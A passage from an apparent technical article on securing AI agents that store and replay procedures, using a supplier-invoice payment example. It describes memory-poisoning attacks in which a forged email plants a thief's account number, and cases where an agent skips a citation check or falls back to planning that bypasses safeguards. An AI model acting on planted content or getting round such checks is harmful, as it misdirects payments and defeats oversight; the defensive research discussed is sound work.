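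Ouyang and Hou tested the design against three types of planted memory in scripted runs without a live model. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. They then tested a live model on six banking cases, where the planted content succeeded in only one even without a defence. When the researchers made the agent easier to mislead, the planted content succeeded in all six cases with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. Six cases is a small sample, and the scripted runs test whether the rule works once the links are known, which is easier than finding the links.

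The estimates matter more as the chain gets longer. In one of their simulations, the weight of the *K*th link is

*w* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1)

The first link has a weight of 0.9, the fourth 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, an entry four steps from the email is still treated as untrusted, but an entry five steps away is treated as trusted. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five. A lower threshold catches more of these chains but brings the system closer to the strict rule, under which every input counts.

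### Who may raise a label

The strict rule soon makes almost everything untrusted. Suppose one in twenty of the items an agent reads comes from outside, and a run involves 40 items. If the items are independent, the chance that at least one comes from outside is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. For a procedure that draws on three such runs, it is 99.8%. The problem is worse in accounts, where every invoice comes from a supplier, so an agent following the strict rule could never learn to pay one.

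A company can reduce the problem by labelling individual values. The thief's account number and Harrow's invoice number both came from outside, but a wrong invoice number does little harm. MemLineage can also replace an untrusted value in a tool call with an authorized one from a trusted source. For the invoice, software would discard the account number from the email and use the one in the supplier register, provided that the register entry has a trustworthy history.

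Eventually, though, a supplier will really change its bank, and the news will come from outside. Somebody must then have the authority to raise the label, a step security researchers call endorsement. The accounts agent should not have this authority, because an attacker could write text that persuades it to raise the label. A run of successful payments doesn't justify raising the label either, because payments to a thief's account also go through.

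Chen and colleagues propose a four-part test for the related question of whether an agent may turn evidence from one episode into something more general or more powerful. The authorization must cover the new role, the item's safety properties must still hold in the new setting, nobody may have discarded evidence against the item, and it must remain traceable to its source. They add that success on one task may justify keeping the evidence but does not by itself authorize a general procedure.

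The grounds for the new account number could be a phone call in which an employee rings Harrow on the phone number in the original contract and Harrow confirms the account. In PROV terms, the call is an activity that used the contract and generated a confirmed account number, and the employee is the responsible agent. Software can use this record to check the grounds. If the employee took the phone number from the email, the confirmation derives from the email too, and software can reject it. The employee's decision should raise the label of the account number only, not the rest of the email, which might also ask the company to pay early.

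The four steps also come from a trace that includes outside text, but they need a different kind of review. An employee can read them and judge whether they describe how the company normally pays, but can't tell whether an account number is genuine by looking at it. If the company asks employees to approve every untrusted item, they will probably start approving without reading, so the company should request approval only for the few values that could send money to the wrong place.

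Refusing too much also causes problems. Lin and colleagues warn that defences can discard legitimate content and that aggressive filtering can make useful memory unavailable. For example, an accounts agent that refuses every changed account will pay real suppliers late.

### What each kind of record proves

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. If the signature is valid, the file came from someone with that key, and nobody has changed it since. But the accounts agent can sign a summary that contains the thief's account number, and the signature will still be valid. It shows who wrote the file, but not what information the writer relied on. Ouyang and Hou designed their system to address this weakness.

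| Record | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who issued the file, and that nobody has altered it | The signer copied a false number |
| Citation or derivation link | What the text was based on | The source is a forgery |
| Integrity label | The lowest trust level among the recorded inputs | Nobody recorded the harmful input, or a trusted employee made a typing error |

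None of these records shows that a procedure is correct or still valid. Suppose the finance manager wrote and signed the payment steps in March, and they have the highest label. After the bank changes its form in June, an agent that follows those steps will send the wrong amount. The signature on an old version also remains valid after the company replaces that version, so software that checks only signatures would accept the old version again. An untrusted label doesn't mean the content is false, either. A genuine email from Harrow gets the same label as the forgery.

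These records are also only as secure as the software that keeps them. Ouyang and Hou assume that an attacker cannot steal the signing keys or alter the program that runs the agent. An attacker who can do either could produce a false history with valid signatures. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few reports of traces that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

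Ding and colleagues point out that keeping the history in a log nobody can alter conflicts with requests to erase personal data. If Harrow's owner trades under his own name, his bank details may be personal data. The company could store the emails where it can delete them and keep only their hashes in the permanent log. After a deletion, the log would still show that the procedure came from an email, but an investigator could no longer read it.

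## Checks at the moment of reuse

Suppose a new invoice from Harrow, for £2,350, arrives on 25 June. The agent finds the invoice procedure in its library, and software can now use the record to decide whether the procedure may run. A careful replay goes in this order:

1. The search drops withdrawn and expired procedures and those written for other tools. A model then judges whether the document is an invoice.
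2. Software tests the preconditions against live data. The ledger must show the invoice as open, with no payment in progress, and the supplier register must have a confirmed account.
3. Software confirms that a current approval covers Harrow, the amount and today's date.
4. The agent runs one step.
5. Software or the agent compares the result with the expected observation for that step.
6. The run continues with the next step, falls back to fresh planning, or stops.

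The first stage can be rough because the later stages catch its mistakes. The agent asks for permission after checking the preconditions, so that nobody has to approve a payment for an invoice the company has already paid.

What should happen after a failed check depends on what failed.

| Failed check | Example | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | The document is a credit note | Look for another procedure or plan afresh |
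| Precondition | The ledger shows the invoice as paid | Stop |
| Permission | The approval has ended | Stop and ask the finance manager |
| Expected observation | The portal has moved its download link | Plan this step afresh, then return to the procedure |
| Expected observation | The review page shows £23.50 | Stop before submitting and ask an employee |
| Expected observation | The bank's page times out after submission | Find out whether the payment exists |

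Making a new plan helps when the agent is still allowed to pursue the goal but the recorded route no longer works. The agent can then rejoin the procedure at whichever step has its conditions met, as PLANEX did with its kernels. A new plan doesn't help if an approval has lapsed, because the agent would still lack permission.

Falling back on fresh planning can also bypass a procedure's checks. If the register has no confirmed account for Harrow, the procedure stops. The model might then take an account number from an email, and checks attached only to the procedure would not run. The company should therefore put the most important checks in the software that sends payments, so that they apply to every payment, with or without a stored procedure.

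### Four kinds of check in AgentRR

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentRR, a design from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that builds checks into each stored routine. AgentRR adapts "record and replay", a technique programmers use to reproduce bugs. It records a person or an agent doing a task, summarizes the traces into "experiences", and replays those.

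AgentRR keeps experiences at several levels of detail. A low-level experience is a sequence of exact clicks or program calls, which runs fast but works only while the page layout stays the same. A high-level experience describes the plan, and a model works out the actions. AgentRR aims to use the most detailed level that still has the highest success rate, and falls back to a higher level if that one fails.

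For the invoice, the low-level version could be a script that fills in the bank's form. Renaming the amount field would stop the script and trigger the fallback. The change to pence would not stop the script, so the fallback works only if something detects the failure.

In AgentRR this is the job of check functions, which test four things.

| Kind of check | Example from Feng and colleagues | Invoice example |
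|---|---|---|
| Execution flow | An ordering agent must not pay before the user confirms | No payment before the match with the purchase order |
| State preconditions | Some form fields must be complete before others | The ledger shows the invoice as open |
| Parameters | Values must agree with the user's task | The review page shows £2,350 |
| Safety invariants | A loop must run the right number of times | A batch run pays each invoice once |

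Feng and colleagues describe the check functions as a trusted computing base, a security term for the part of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be safe. A small base is easier to audit. The agent's model can make mistakes without breaking the user's safety rules, as long as the functions express those rules correctly and run every time.

That guarantee is weaker for some check functions than for others. An employee can read ten lines of code that compare two amounts. AgentRR also allows a check function to be a plain-language description that a second model applies. Feng and colleagues ask that this model be much smaller than the agent's, but nobody can audit even a small model by reading it. A model may also write the check functions, and if it misread the task, they could contain the same mistake.

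The evidence for AgentRR is one case study, in which it fills in an online form. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the same form without completing it. They describe AgentRR as quick but give no success rate for it. They also don't test how often the check functions stop bad runs or block good ones.

The case study shows how a check can be too strict. A user recorded two traces, one with the fields filled in order and one with them filled out of order. The system later rejected an attempt to enter the date after the gate, because no valid trace contained that order. The rejection is right if the choice of gate depends on the date, but if the order was just the user's habit, the check blocks a harmless run. For payments, an unnecessary refusal delays an employee by a few minutes, so strict checks are a reasonable default. Feng and colleagues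 similarly generalize cautiously and concentrate on repetitive tasks such as forms and hotel bookings.

### Comparing the present with the recording

Muscle Mem, an open-source library from May 2025, records an agent's tool calls and repeats them without a model when the task comes up again. The programmer decides what to check before reuse. Its developer, edunteman (2025), explained in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that agents working from images of old Windows software could cost around $40 an hour and take five times as long as a person. Ordinary scripts were cheaper but broke on unusual cases.

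Each check in Muscle Mem is a pair of functions:

- Capture() → *T* reads the features of the environment that matter and saves them as data of some type *T*.
- Compare(*current*: *T*, *candidate*: *T*) → true or false decides whether the present features are close enough to the saved ones.

Checks can run before and after each step. If one fails, the agent takes over from that point.

The difficulty is choosing what to capture. An example that came with the library compared screenshots by converting them into lists of numbers and measuring their similarity. One reader, who had tried something like this, replied that there was no clear threshold, since even the clock in the corner of the screen changes the result. For the invoice, only the word "open" or "paid" matters, so a programmer could have Capture read that word from the ledger instead. Another reader pointed out that the right features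 depend on the action. The agent has to know which folder it is in before it runs a command that deletes everything there, and it has to know that the user doesn't want the changes before it closes a file without saving.

The check must also test whether a value is still valid, which is different from whether it matches the recording. Suppose Capture saves the end date of the finance manager's approval, 30 June. On 1 July the approval has expired, but the end date is unchanged, so a Compare function that looks for a match returns true. The function has to compare the end date with today's date. The amount on a new invoice, however, should differ from the recorded amount, and the check must allow that.

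In the same thread, edunteman listed this second problem among the open questions. Muscle Mem had no settled way to handle values that come from the user's request or an earlier step, or to mark features that should change. In *Show HN*, edunteman describes a later product, Butter, that addresses part of the problem. It stores and replays a model's responses and can treat names and addresses as variables. The developer's launch posts describe the products but include no measurements of how often a check wrongly allowed or prevented a replay.

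### Copilot checks its sources

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has used checks of this type in a widely available product since January 2026. GitHub (2026) announced a memory that stores small facts, such as a naming convention, about a repository (a project's collection of code). It checks these facts against the current code before use and removes them after 28 days. Only some of them tell an agent what to do.

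*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, a post by GitHub, describes a system in which each memory has a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to lines of code. In one example, the fact is that a version number must be the same in three places, and the citations point to the three files. When a later agent receives a memory, its instructions are to open the cited lines. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the cited lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date.

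GitHub considered a separate service to clean up all the memories, but decided it would be complex and expensive. Checking a few lines when they are needed added no significant delay in its tests. This works because checking a fact is much easier than finding it. An agent might have to read hundreds of files to discover that three version numbers must agree, but it can confirm the numbers by opening three files.

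To test the checks, GitHub planted false memories with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but doesn't give the number of cases. These false memories were also fairly easy to detect. In a harder test, a false memory would cite real code that seems to support it, as the forged email seems to support the account number in step 3.

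GitHub also ran a randomized comparison in which developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not (GitHub reports *p* < 0.00001). For code review, positive feedback on comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both experiments compared memory with no memory, so they did not measure the separate effect of the citation checks. That would require a third group of agents that used the same memories without checking them. A merge also shows only that a developer accepted the change, which may still contain a fault.

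The post says that the agent is "prompted to verify" a memory, so the check depends on the model following an instruction. GitHub's documentation goes further and says that Copilot uses only validated facts, but it doesn't describe any software that would block an unchecked fact. An agent that skipped the check and stored the memory again would renew the memory's date without any new evidence. For a payment, software should run the check itself and refuse to continue if the check fails.

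The expiry rule has also become more precise. According to the documentation, Copilot deletes an entry that has gone unused for 28 days, and may restart the count when an agent successfully validates and uses it. This suits code that many people work on every day better than it would suit an accounts office, where a procedure for a monthly invoice usually goes 30 or 31 days between uses and the agent would keep losing it just before it was needed.

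In June 2026 the documentation still described Copilot Memory as a public preview. It was on by default for individual subscribers, but companies had to enable it. Since May, administrators have been able to turn it off for a single repository, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) warns that this leaves existing facts in storage. The trade article *Copilot JetBrains* reports that the feature also became available in JetBrains' programming tools in August.

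### The gap between checking and acting

A check shows only what was true when it ran. If an agent reads the ledger at 10:00 and submits a payment at 10:02, a colleague could pay the same invoice at 10:01, and it would be paid twice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The gap is common in agents' work. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually labelled 56 of 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, as exposed. In an exposed task, one tool call reads something and a later one assumes it hasn't changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes follow-up work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. It arises there because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

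Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools caught 14% of the exposed plans the agent produced. The third defence combined two tools into one, so the model no longer ran between the check and the action. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of executed runs with the weakness fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

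A shorter gap between check and action matters most when an attacker can choose the moment. Accidental changes are more likely to cause problems when the delay is long. If an invoice's status changes at a random moment about once a month, the chance that it changes within 1.7 seconds is less than one in a million. But if the agent reads the ledger at 5 p.m. and pays at 9 a.m. the next day, the chance is about 2%. Repeating the check just before payment removes most of that risk.

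To close the gap between the check and the change completely, the system that holds the data must do both in one step. One way is a conditional request, in which the ledger gives each version of an entry a tag and the agent sends back the tag it read along with its change. If someone has edited the entry in the meantime, the tags differ and the ledger rejects the change. Web servers have a standard form of this, with its own error code for a failed condition.

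Another way is to use a transaction, a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. With suitable settings, nobody else can change the data partway through. A single transaction could read an invoice's status and record a payment. But the ledger belongs to the company and the payment happens at the bank, and a transaction in one does not cover the other.

The company can get most of the protection by reserving the invoice first:

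1. In one operation, the ledger changes the status from "open" to "payment in progress", but only if it is still "open".
2. If the change succeeds, the agent submits the payment. If it fails, the agent stops.
3. When the bank lists the payment as settled, the ledger changes the status to "paid".

If the agent and a colleague try to pay at the same time, only one of them can mark the invoice "in progress". If the agent crashes after doing so, the invoice stays "in progress" until somebody investigates, so the likely harm is a late payment rather than a duplicate. The method fails if the colleague pays on the bank's website without updating the ledger. The company could prevent that by requiring every payment to go through the same software.

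Web forms often don't support conditional requests or transactions, so the agent has to rely on checks at each step. It can read the status again while the review page is open and then submit immediately. This leaves a second or two between the check and the submission, which is acceptable for most invoices but may be too long for an account balance that changes constantly.

### When the bank does not answer

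If the connection drops when the agent submits the £2,350 payment, the agent can't tell whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid and its reply got lost. If the bank did pay and the agent submits again, Harrow receives £4,700.

An idempotency key solves this. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The company's software creates a unique key for the payment and sends it with the request. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no more money. The agent can then retry after a timeout without knowing whether the first request went through.

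Ordinary code, rather than the model, should create the key and save it in the ledger before the first request, so that it survives a crash. If the model makes up a new key for each attempt, as a restarted agent might, the bank will treat a retry as a second payment. A retry after an unknown outcome must use the same key. If the bank definitely rejected the payment, for example because the account lacked funds, a later attempt needs a new key. Otherwise the bank may return the old rejection.

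Each key should stand for one intended payment. If the company pays an invoice in two instalments, a key made only from the invoice number would block the second. Adding the instalment number to the key fixes this. Many services also refuse a repeated key if the amount or the account has changed, which helps expose a model that altered the request between attempts.

Banks and payment services usually keep keys only for a limited time, so a key from March may not prevent a repeat payment in July. Keys also don't prevent the agent from paying a bill that a colleague has already paid by hand, or from sending money to a thief's account. If the bank offers only a web form without keys, the agent can put a unique reference on each payment and look for it in the payment list after a timeout. If the reference is listed, the bank received the payment, but a missing reference may only mean that the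 payment hasn't appeared yet, so the agent should wait or ask an employee.

### Why an old approval does not cover a new payment

The trace of a successful payment may include the finance manager's approval, but that approval does not authorize another payment when the agent replays the procedure. The manager approved a certain amount to a certain supplier, based on the facts known that day. By the next invoice, the amount is different, the supplier may be in dispute with the company, and the manager may have changed her mind. Ding and colleagues give the related example of a saved login that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. A working login shows that the bank will accept the payment, but not that the manager has approved it.

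An approval for one payment should name the invoice, the account and the amount, and software should mark it as used when the money leaves. If the agent changes any of these details, it needs a new approval. A standing approval, like the one for Harrow until 30 June, covers many payments within limits. The manager must be able to withdraw it at any time, so software has to look up the current version before each payment instead of relying on a copy in the stored procedure, which would remain after she withdrew the original.

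Asking a person about every payment would avoid standing approvals, but Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that busy people soon approve everything and the check becomes a fiction. Metere's proposal is to ask less often about skills that somebody has verified. Each skill carries one of four levels:

- Unverified: a person decides on every irreversible action.
- Declared: a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a stated list of capabilities. Software approves irreversible actions on that list automatically.
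- Tested: the skill has also passed tests under attack.
- Formal: a program has also produced a proof, which another program can check, that the skill stays within its list.

The company that runs the agent, or someone acting for it, sets the level before the session starts. The agent can't raise it or edit the skill unnoticed. The signature on an outdated procedure remains valid, so software rejects an older signed version once it has received a newer one.

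These levels apply to the skill, not to the individual payments that the finance manager approves. A procedure that has been examined and signed, and that works as described, can still pay an invoice the company disputes. If the company gave the invoice procedure the "declared" level and listed payments up to £5,000, Metere's gate would let every such payment through without anyone's approval. The company should therefore keep the separate lookup of the current approval. Metere's design can accommodate this lookup because the component that approves or denies an action can read its rules from a file that the model cannot access.

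### Proving what a procedure cannot do

The "formal" level had no method behind it until a companion paper. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, defines the property to prove. Let *D* be the set of capabilities that a skill declares, such as reading files in one folder or contacting one website. Let *τ* be the trace of a session and Π(*τ*) the set of capabilities that appear in it. The skill is contained if

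Π(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

for every session that the software admits. Metere divides the problem because a skill has two parts. Its scripts are ordinary programs, which other programs can analyse. The model that reads its instructions is unpredictable, so Metere assumes that it may attempt anything and controls only what gets through.

Three methods cover the two parts. The first analyses each script without running it and lists every effect it could have. If the analysis can't interpret some code, such as a command that the script assembles while running, it treats that code as capable of any effect. The second method forces every tool call through one function that accepts only calls in *D*. The third searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for one in which something changes without a matching approval in the log. In Metere's worked example, the first method showed that a skill for summarizing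 web pages also wrote to a folder it had not declared.

The result is narrower than Metere's definition, which counts even a request that software denies as part of the trace. The second method can keep such a request from having an effect, which is what a company needs, but it can't stop a model from making one.

Metere's released program is also simpler than the theory. The proof assumes an analysis that misses nothing, but the program searches scripts for text patterns, so it can miss effects that nobody wrote a pattern for. Its third method tries every sequence one by one. Metere calculates that ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million sequences, which a computer can search. But the worked example has three capabilities and 100 calls, which give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰ sequences. That example relied on Z3, a program that can rule out many sequences at once, but Z3 is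 optional in the released version. The released code passes 53 unit tests, but Metere gives no figures for how it performs on a large set of real skills.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a skill's code. It assigns each operation a resource and a level of access. For example, fetching a web page needs read access to the network, and sending data needs write access. An analysis then finds the highest level of access the code requires for each resource. If none of these levels exceeds what the skill declares, no single operation does either. The theorem covers only the code, not written instructions such as a line that tells the agent to pay a new account.

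How much such a proof protects the company depends on how precisely the capabilities describe the danger. "Write access to the network" covers a payment to a thief as well as one to Harrow. Metere's basic list has a capability for payments, pay(*token*, *amount*), which specifies the currency and the sum but not the recipient. A company can extend the list, and here it should add the recipient and require that the recipient match the confirmed account in the register. The forged account number would then fail the check even if it had been in the procedure since March.

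The proof would still allow a procedure to pay the same invoice twice, since both payments are within its limits. A limit on each payment doesn't restrict the total either, so twenty payments of £5,000 would all pass and come to £100,000. The payment software should therefore keep a running total for each supplier and refuse any payment that would take that total over a monthly limit.

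## Finding outdated procedures before they are run

The checks in a replay can stop a payment when the bank's form has changed, but by then the invoice is due and somebody has to rewrite the procedure in a hurry. A company that learns of the change a week earlier has time to repair the steps and test them. It can recheck a procedure when it reaches a certain age or when something it depends on reportedly changes, or it can run the procedure regularly as a trial. Rechecking by age takes the least effort, while trial runs find the largest number of outdated procedures.

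### Rechecking by age

An age rule needs only the date of the last check. As an invented case, suppose that half of all procedures break within 180 days of a check and that the risk is the same every day. After *t* days, the share that still works is 2^(−*t*/180). At 28 days, the period after which Copilot deletes an unused memory, that share is 0.90, so about 10% of procedures are broken. The average over the interval is lower, because breakages build up gradually. With a check every *T* days, the average share of broken procedures is

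1 − (1 − 2^(−*T*/180)) / (*T* · ln 2 / 180)

which is about 5% when *T* is 28.

| Days between checks | Broken just before the next check | Broken on average | Checks per procedure per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 52 |
| 28 | 10% | 5% | 13 |
| 92 | 30% | 16% | 4 |

The invoice record has an interval of 92 days, from 16 June to 16 September. Weekly checks would be much safer, but about 97% of them would find nothing wrong.

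Testing a procedure shortly before it runs can help more than testing it more often. Harrow sends one invoice a month. If an employee tests the procedure just after each payment, there is an 11% chance that it will be broken at the next payment, 30 days later. Testing it the day before each payment reduces that chance to 0.4%, provided the test finds every fault. Both plans take twelve tests a year, and the second leaves a day for repairs.

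Nobody has measured the half-life of stored procedures. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, reconstructing the edit histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub. After creation, 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five changes and 4% had more than 20. Among skills that changed more than once, 83.1% of the gaps between changes were shorter than a week and 6.0% were longer than a month. But an edit doesn't always mean that a skill had broken. In a closer analysis of frequently edited skills, about half the changes improved something that already worked. A skill that nobody edits may still be correct, or its owner may have forgotten about it.

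The edit histories suggest that one checking interval won't suit a whole library. Of the skills with more than 20 changes, 86.9% came with scripts, reference documents or files specific to one project, and Huang and colleagues conclude that skills tied closely to a project need the most upkeep. An annual check may be enough for the accounts agent's procedure for formatting the weekly sales report, which depends on very little outside the company. The payment procedure probably needs checking more often, because it depends on a website that the bank can change on any day.

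Some systems use age only to rank procedures. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps through their screens and stores each workflow with its creation time and retrieval count. The agent's search favours recent and frequently used workflows. This ranking helps when the library already has a newer version of a workflow, but it does not detect that the old one has stopped working.

### Waiting for a reported change

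The company can check procedures when it sees a sign of change, rather than on fixed dates. Such signs include a notice from the bank, a new version of a software package or a web address that no longer works. Software can find some of them by comparing records. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a program that stores a description of each tool with a hash of the file the description came from. If the file no longer matches the hash, the program marks the description as invalid. In a small benchmark, two of the four modes tested caught all 35 unsafe changes. The benchmark does not cover cases where somebody replaces the service behind a tool but keeps the tool's name.

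The change from pounds to pence could be just as hard to see. If the payment form keeps the same fields and only its help page mentions pence, comparing tool descriptions would show no difference. Such rules are common. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,501 published descriptions of programming interfaces and found that 40.1% stated at least one rule in prose that the machine-readable part left out. They then sent faulty requests to live services from 27 vendors. When the broken rule was machine-readable, the service reported the error in all 111 cases. When the rule existed only in prose, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. Models working with the results detected only 12% of the silent failures.

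Too many alarms are also a problem. A procedure may mention a dozen addresses, version numbers and file names, and most changes to them don't affect whether it works. An employee who gets an alarm each time the bank reorganizes its help pages will soon stop reading the alarms.

### How SkillGuard decides which changes matter

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard to deal with these false alarms. It first works out what a procedure needs from the outside world, and only then looks for changes. Each outside value that the procedure mentions becomes a contract record with four parts:

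*c* = (*t*, *r*, *v*, *e*)

- *t* is the type of the value, such as a web address, a version number or a configuration setting.
- *r* is its role. An operational value is one the procedure relies on to run correctly. An incidental value could change without affecting the result.
- *v* is the value itself.
- *e* is the evidence span, the passage in the procedure where the value appears.

Suppose the payment step in the invoice procedure reads: "Enter the total in the field amount_pence. Last tested with form version 2.3. For help, see the bank's payment guide." SkillGuard should produce these records:

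| Type | Role | Value | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Operational | amount_pence | "Enter the total in the field amount_pence" |
| Version | Incidental | 2.3 | "Last tested with form version 2.3" |
| Web address | Incidental | Address of the guide | "see the bank's payment guide" |

One program produces records by searching the text for 15 families of patterns, such as addresses and version numbers. A language model adds assumptions that have no fixed pattern and classifies each value by its role. A typical skill yields 15 to 40 records. SkillGuard drops the records of incidental values before it probes anything, so it doesn't raise an alarm if the bank moves its guide.

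A reported change is a second record, *d* = (*t*′, *o*, *n*, *s*), with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. SkillGuard reports a violation when

*r* = operational, and *t* is compatible with *t*′, and (exact(*v*, *o*) or tok₂(*v*, *o*) or typed₁(*t*, *v*, *o*))

The part in brackets compares the value in the procedure with the old value in the report, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The "exact" test accepts two values if they are identical or one contains the other. tok₂ accepts values that share at least two meaningful words, and typed₁ accepts one shared word if the types fit. If the bank reports that "amount-in-pence" is now "minor-units", the old name shares "amount" and "pence" with the procedure's amount_pence, so tok₂ accepts the match and the rule reports a violation.

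The rule needs an old value to compare with the new one. Version 1 of the invoice procedure said only "Submit the payment" and didn't mention pounds, so the rule could not have matched it to a notice about the switch to pence unless the model had inferred the currency unit as an assumption. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard can miss assumptions that are implicit or show up only when the procedure runs.

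SkillGuard also has a live mode that doesn't need a list of reported changes. It checks operational values against public sources, such as package registries and the responses from web addresses. It would have no public source for a bank's payment form, which is behind a login.

### False alarms and missed changes

Fan and colleagues built DriftBench to test the monitor. Each of its 880 cases pairs a skill with either a change or a harmless difference.

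| Part of DriftBench | Cases | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a model proposed and reviewers accepted | 174 | Alarm |
| Real changes from package registries and changelogs | 107 | Alarm |
| Skill and surroundings unchanged | 49 | No alarm |
| Text reformatted | 300 | No alarm |
| A value changed, but not one the skill relies on | 250 | No alarm |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, the cases that should not trigger one. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is 0 to 0.6%. For the 250 hardest controls, in which a value had changed, the upper limit is 1.5%. Ordinary probes, which test every address and version number regardless of its purpose, had a false-alarm rate of 40%.

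The two rates probably come from different samples. Fan and colleagues also report that 60% of the probes' alarms were correct and that the probes found 30% of the real changes. Those figures are consistent only if the sample had about two real changes for every control, while DriftBench has more than two controls for every real change. The probes clearly raise more false alarms, but exactly how many more is uncertain.

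SkillGuard's recall, the share of real changes it found, depended heavily on the language model. It was 76% with Qwen3.6-Plus, between 54% and 62% with three other models, and 24% with Qwen3-235B-A22B. In this test, SkillGuard received the old and new values and only had to connect them to the right skill. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in classifying each value's role. In a sample of 200 values that two people had labelled, SkillGuard recognized 83.4% of the operational ones. It drops the operational values it doesn't recognize before any probe can test them.

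A more realistic study used live mode on 49 real skills. Fan and colleagues decided which skills were outdated before they ran the monitor.

| | Outdated | Still current | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard raised an alarm | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| No alarm | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 22 | 27 | 49 |

Of the 14 alarms, 12 (86%) were counted as correct. Reviewers later decided that the two counted as false were also real changes. But one of them was a redirected documentation page, which Fan and colleagues elsewhere give as an example of a change that may be harmless.

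A pass from SkillGuard is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Of the 35 skills it passed, 10 (29%) were outdated, compared with 45% of all 49 skills, so a pass reduced the risk of using an outdated skill by only about a third. The accounts agent should still run its checks at the moment of payment, even if a monitor raised no alarm the night before.

These percentages would change in a library with fewer outdated procedures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 procedures are outdated, as in the invented case after 28 days, and the monitor has the same error rates as in the live study. It would find about 55 of the outdated procedures and raise about 67 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be false. About 5% of the procedures that passed would be outdated. If the reviewers were right about the two disputed alarms, the monitor would raise far fewer false alarms.

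### What an alarm adds to a repair

If an alarm identifies the failed contract, a model can also use it to find what to edit. Fan and colleagues compared several ways of asking a model to repair an outdated skill.

| What the model had to work with | Successful repairs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only a statement that the skill was outdated | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
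| The failed contract | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |
| Self-refinement, in which the model revises its own answer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |

Repairing a skill with the failed contract took about 10,000 tokens, compared with 18,000 for self-refinement. The difference between 78% and 60% could be due to chance in samples this small, so a plain description of the change may work almost as well.

The repair rate leaves out the changes that SkillGuard never found. In a breakdown of 42 changes by type, SkillGuard found 32 and repaired 25, or 60% of the total. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, it found 8 of 11 outdated skills but repaired only 3.

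A repair counted as successful if every new value appeared in the text and the old values were gone. Nobody ran the repaired skill to see whether it worked. If the bank renamed the field "amount" as "amount_pence", a model could pass this test by changing the name and still enter 4180 instead of 418000 for an invoice of £4,180.

SkillGuard detected two of the three changes to authentication, the way a user proves who they are, but could not repair the procedure after any of them. A full rewrite based on a complete description of the change also failed in all three cases. Fan and colleagues explain that such a change often replaces a whole mechanism instead of a single value. If the bank replaces its password with a code sent to an employee's phone, the procedure needs a new step, a person to perform it and a rule for what to do when that person is away. Three cases are too few for a reliable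 failure rate, but an accounts department should expect to rewrite its login steps by hand.

### Outdated without an error

Software changes are unusually well documented, because each release comes with a patch listing every line that differs from the previous version. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can update skills when given this list. After a release, an old skill still loads and turns up in searches, and nothing marks it as outdated, a problem they call "silent staleness."

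One example is Flask, a toolkit for building websites. Version 2.3.0 removed a setting called FLASK_ENV, which an older skill referred to in a table, in its instructions and in a script. The script sets FLASK_ENV as an environment variable, a named value that other programs can read. Setting a variable that no program reads doesn't cause an error, so this line runs but has no effect.

The benchmark covers 105 releases from 57 software projects. For each release, two models drafted skills from the old version of the project, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. Duan and colleagues then marked every line that the patch showed to be outdated, 12,217 in all, with a median of 92 per release. An agent received the old skills and the patch and had to edit the skills. If *G* is the set of outdated lines and *R* is the set of old lines that the agent removed or changed, then

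recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

precision = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

*F*₁ = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|)

*F*₁ is high only when the agent changes most of the outdated lines and few others. Suppose a release makes 92 lines outdated and an agent changes 28 lines, of which 21 are outdated. Its precision is 75%, but its recall is 23% and its *F*₁ is 35%.

| Model | Recall | Precision | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
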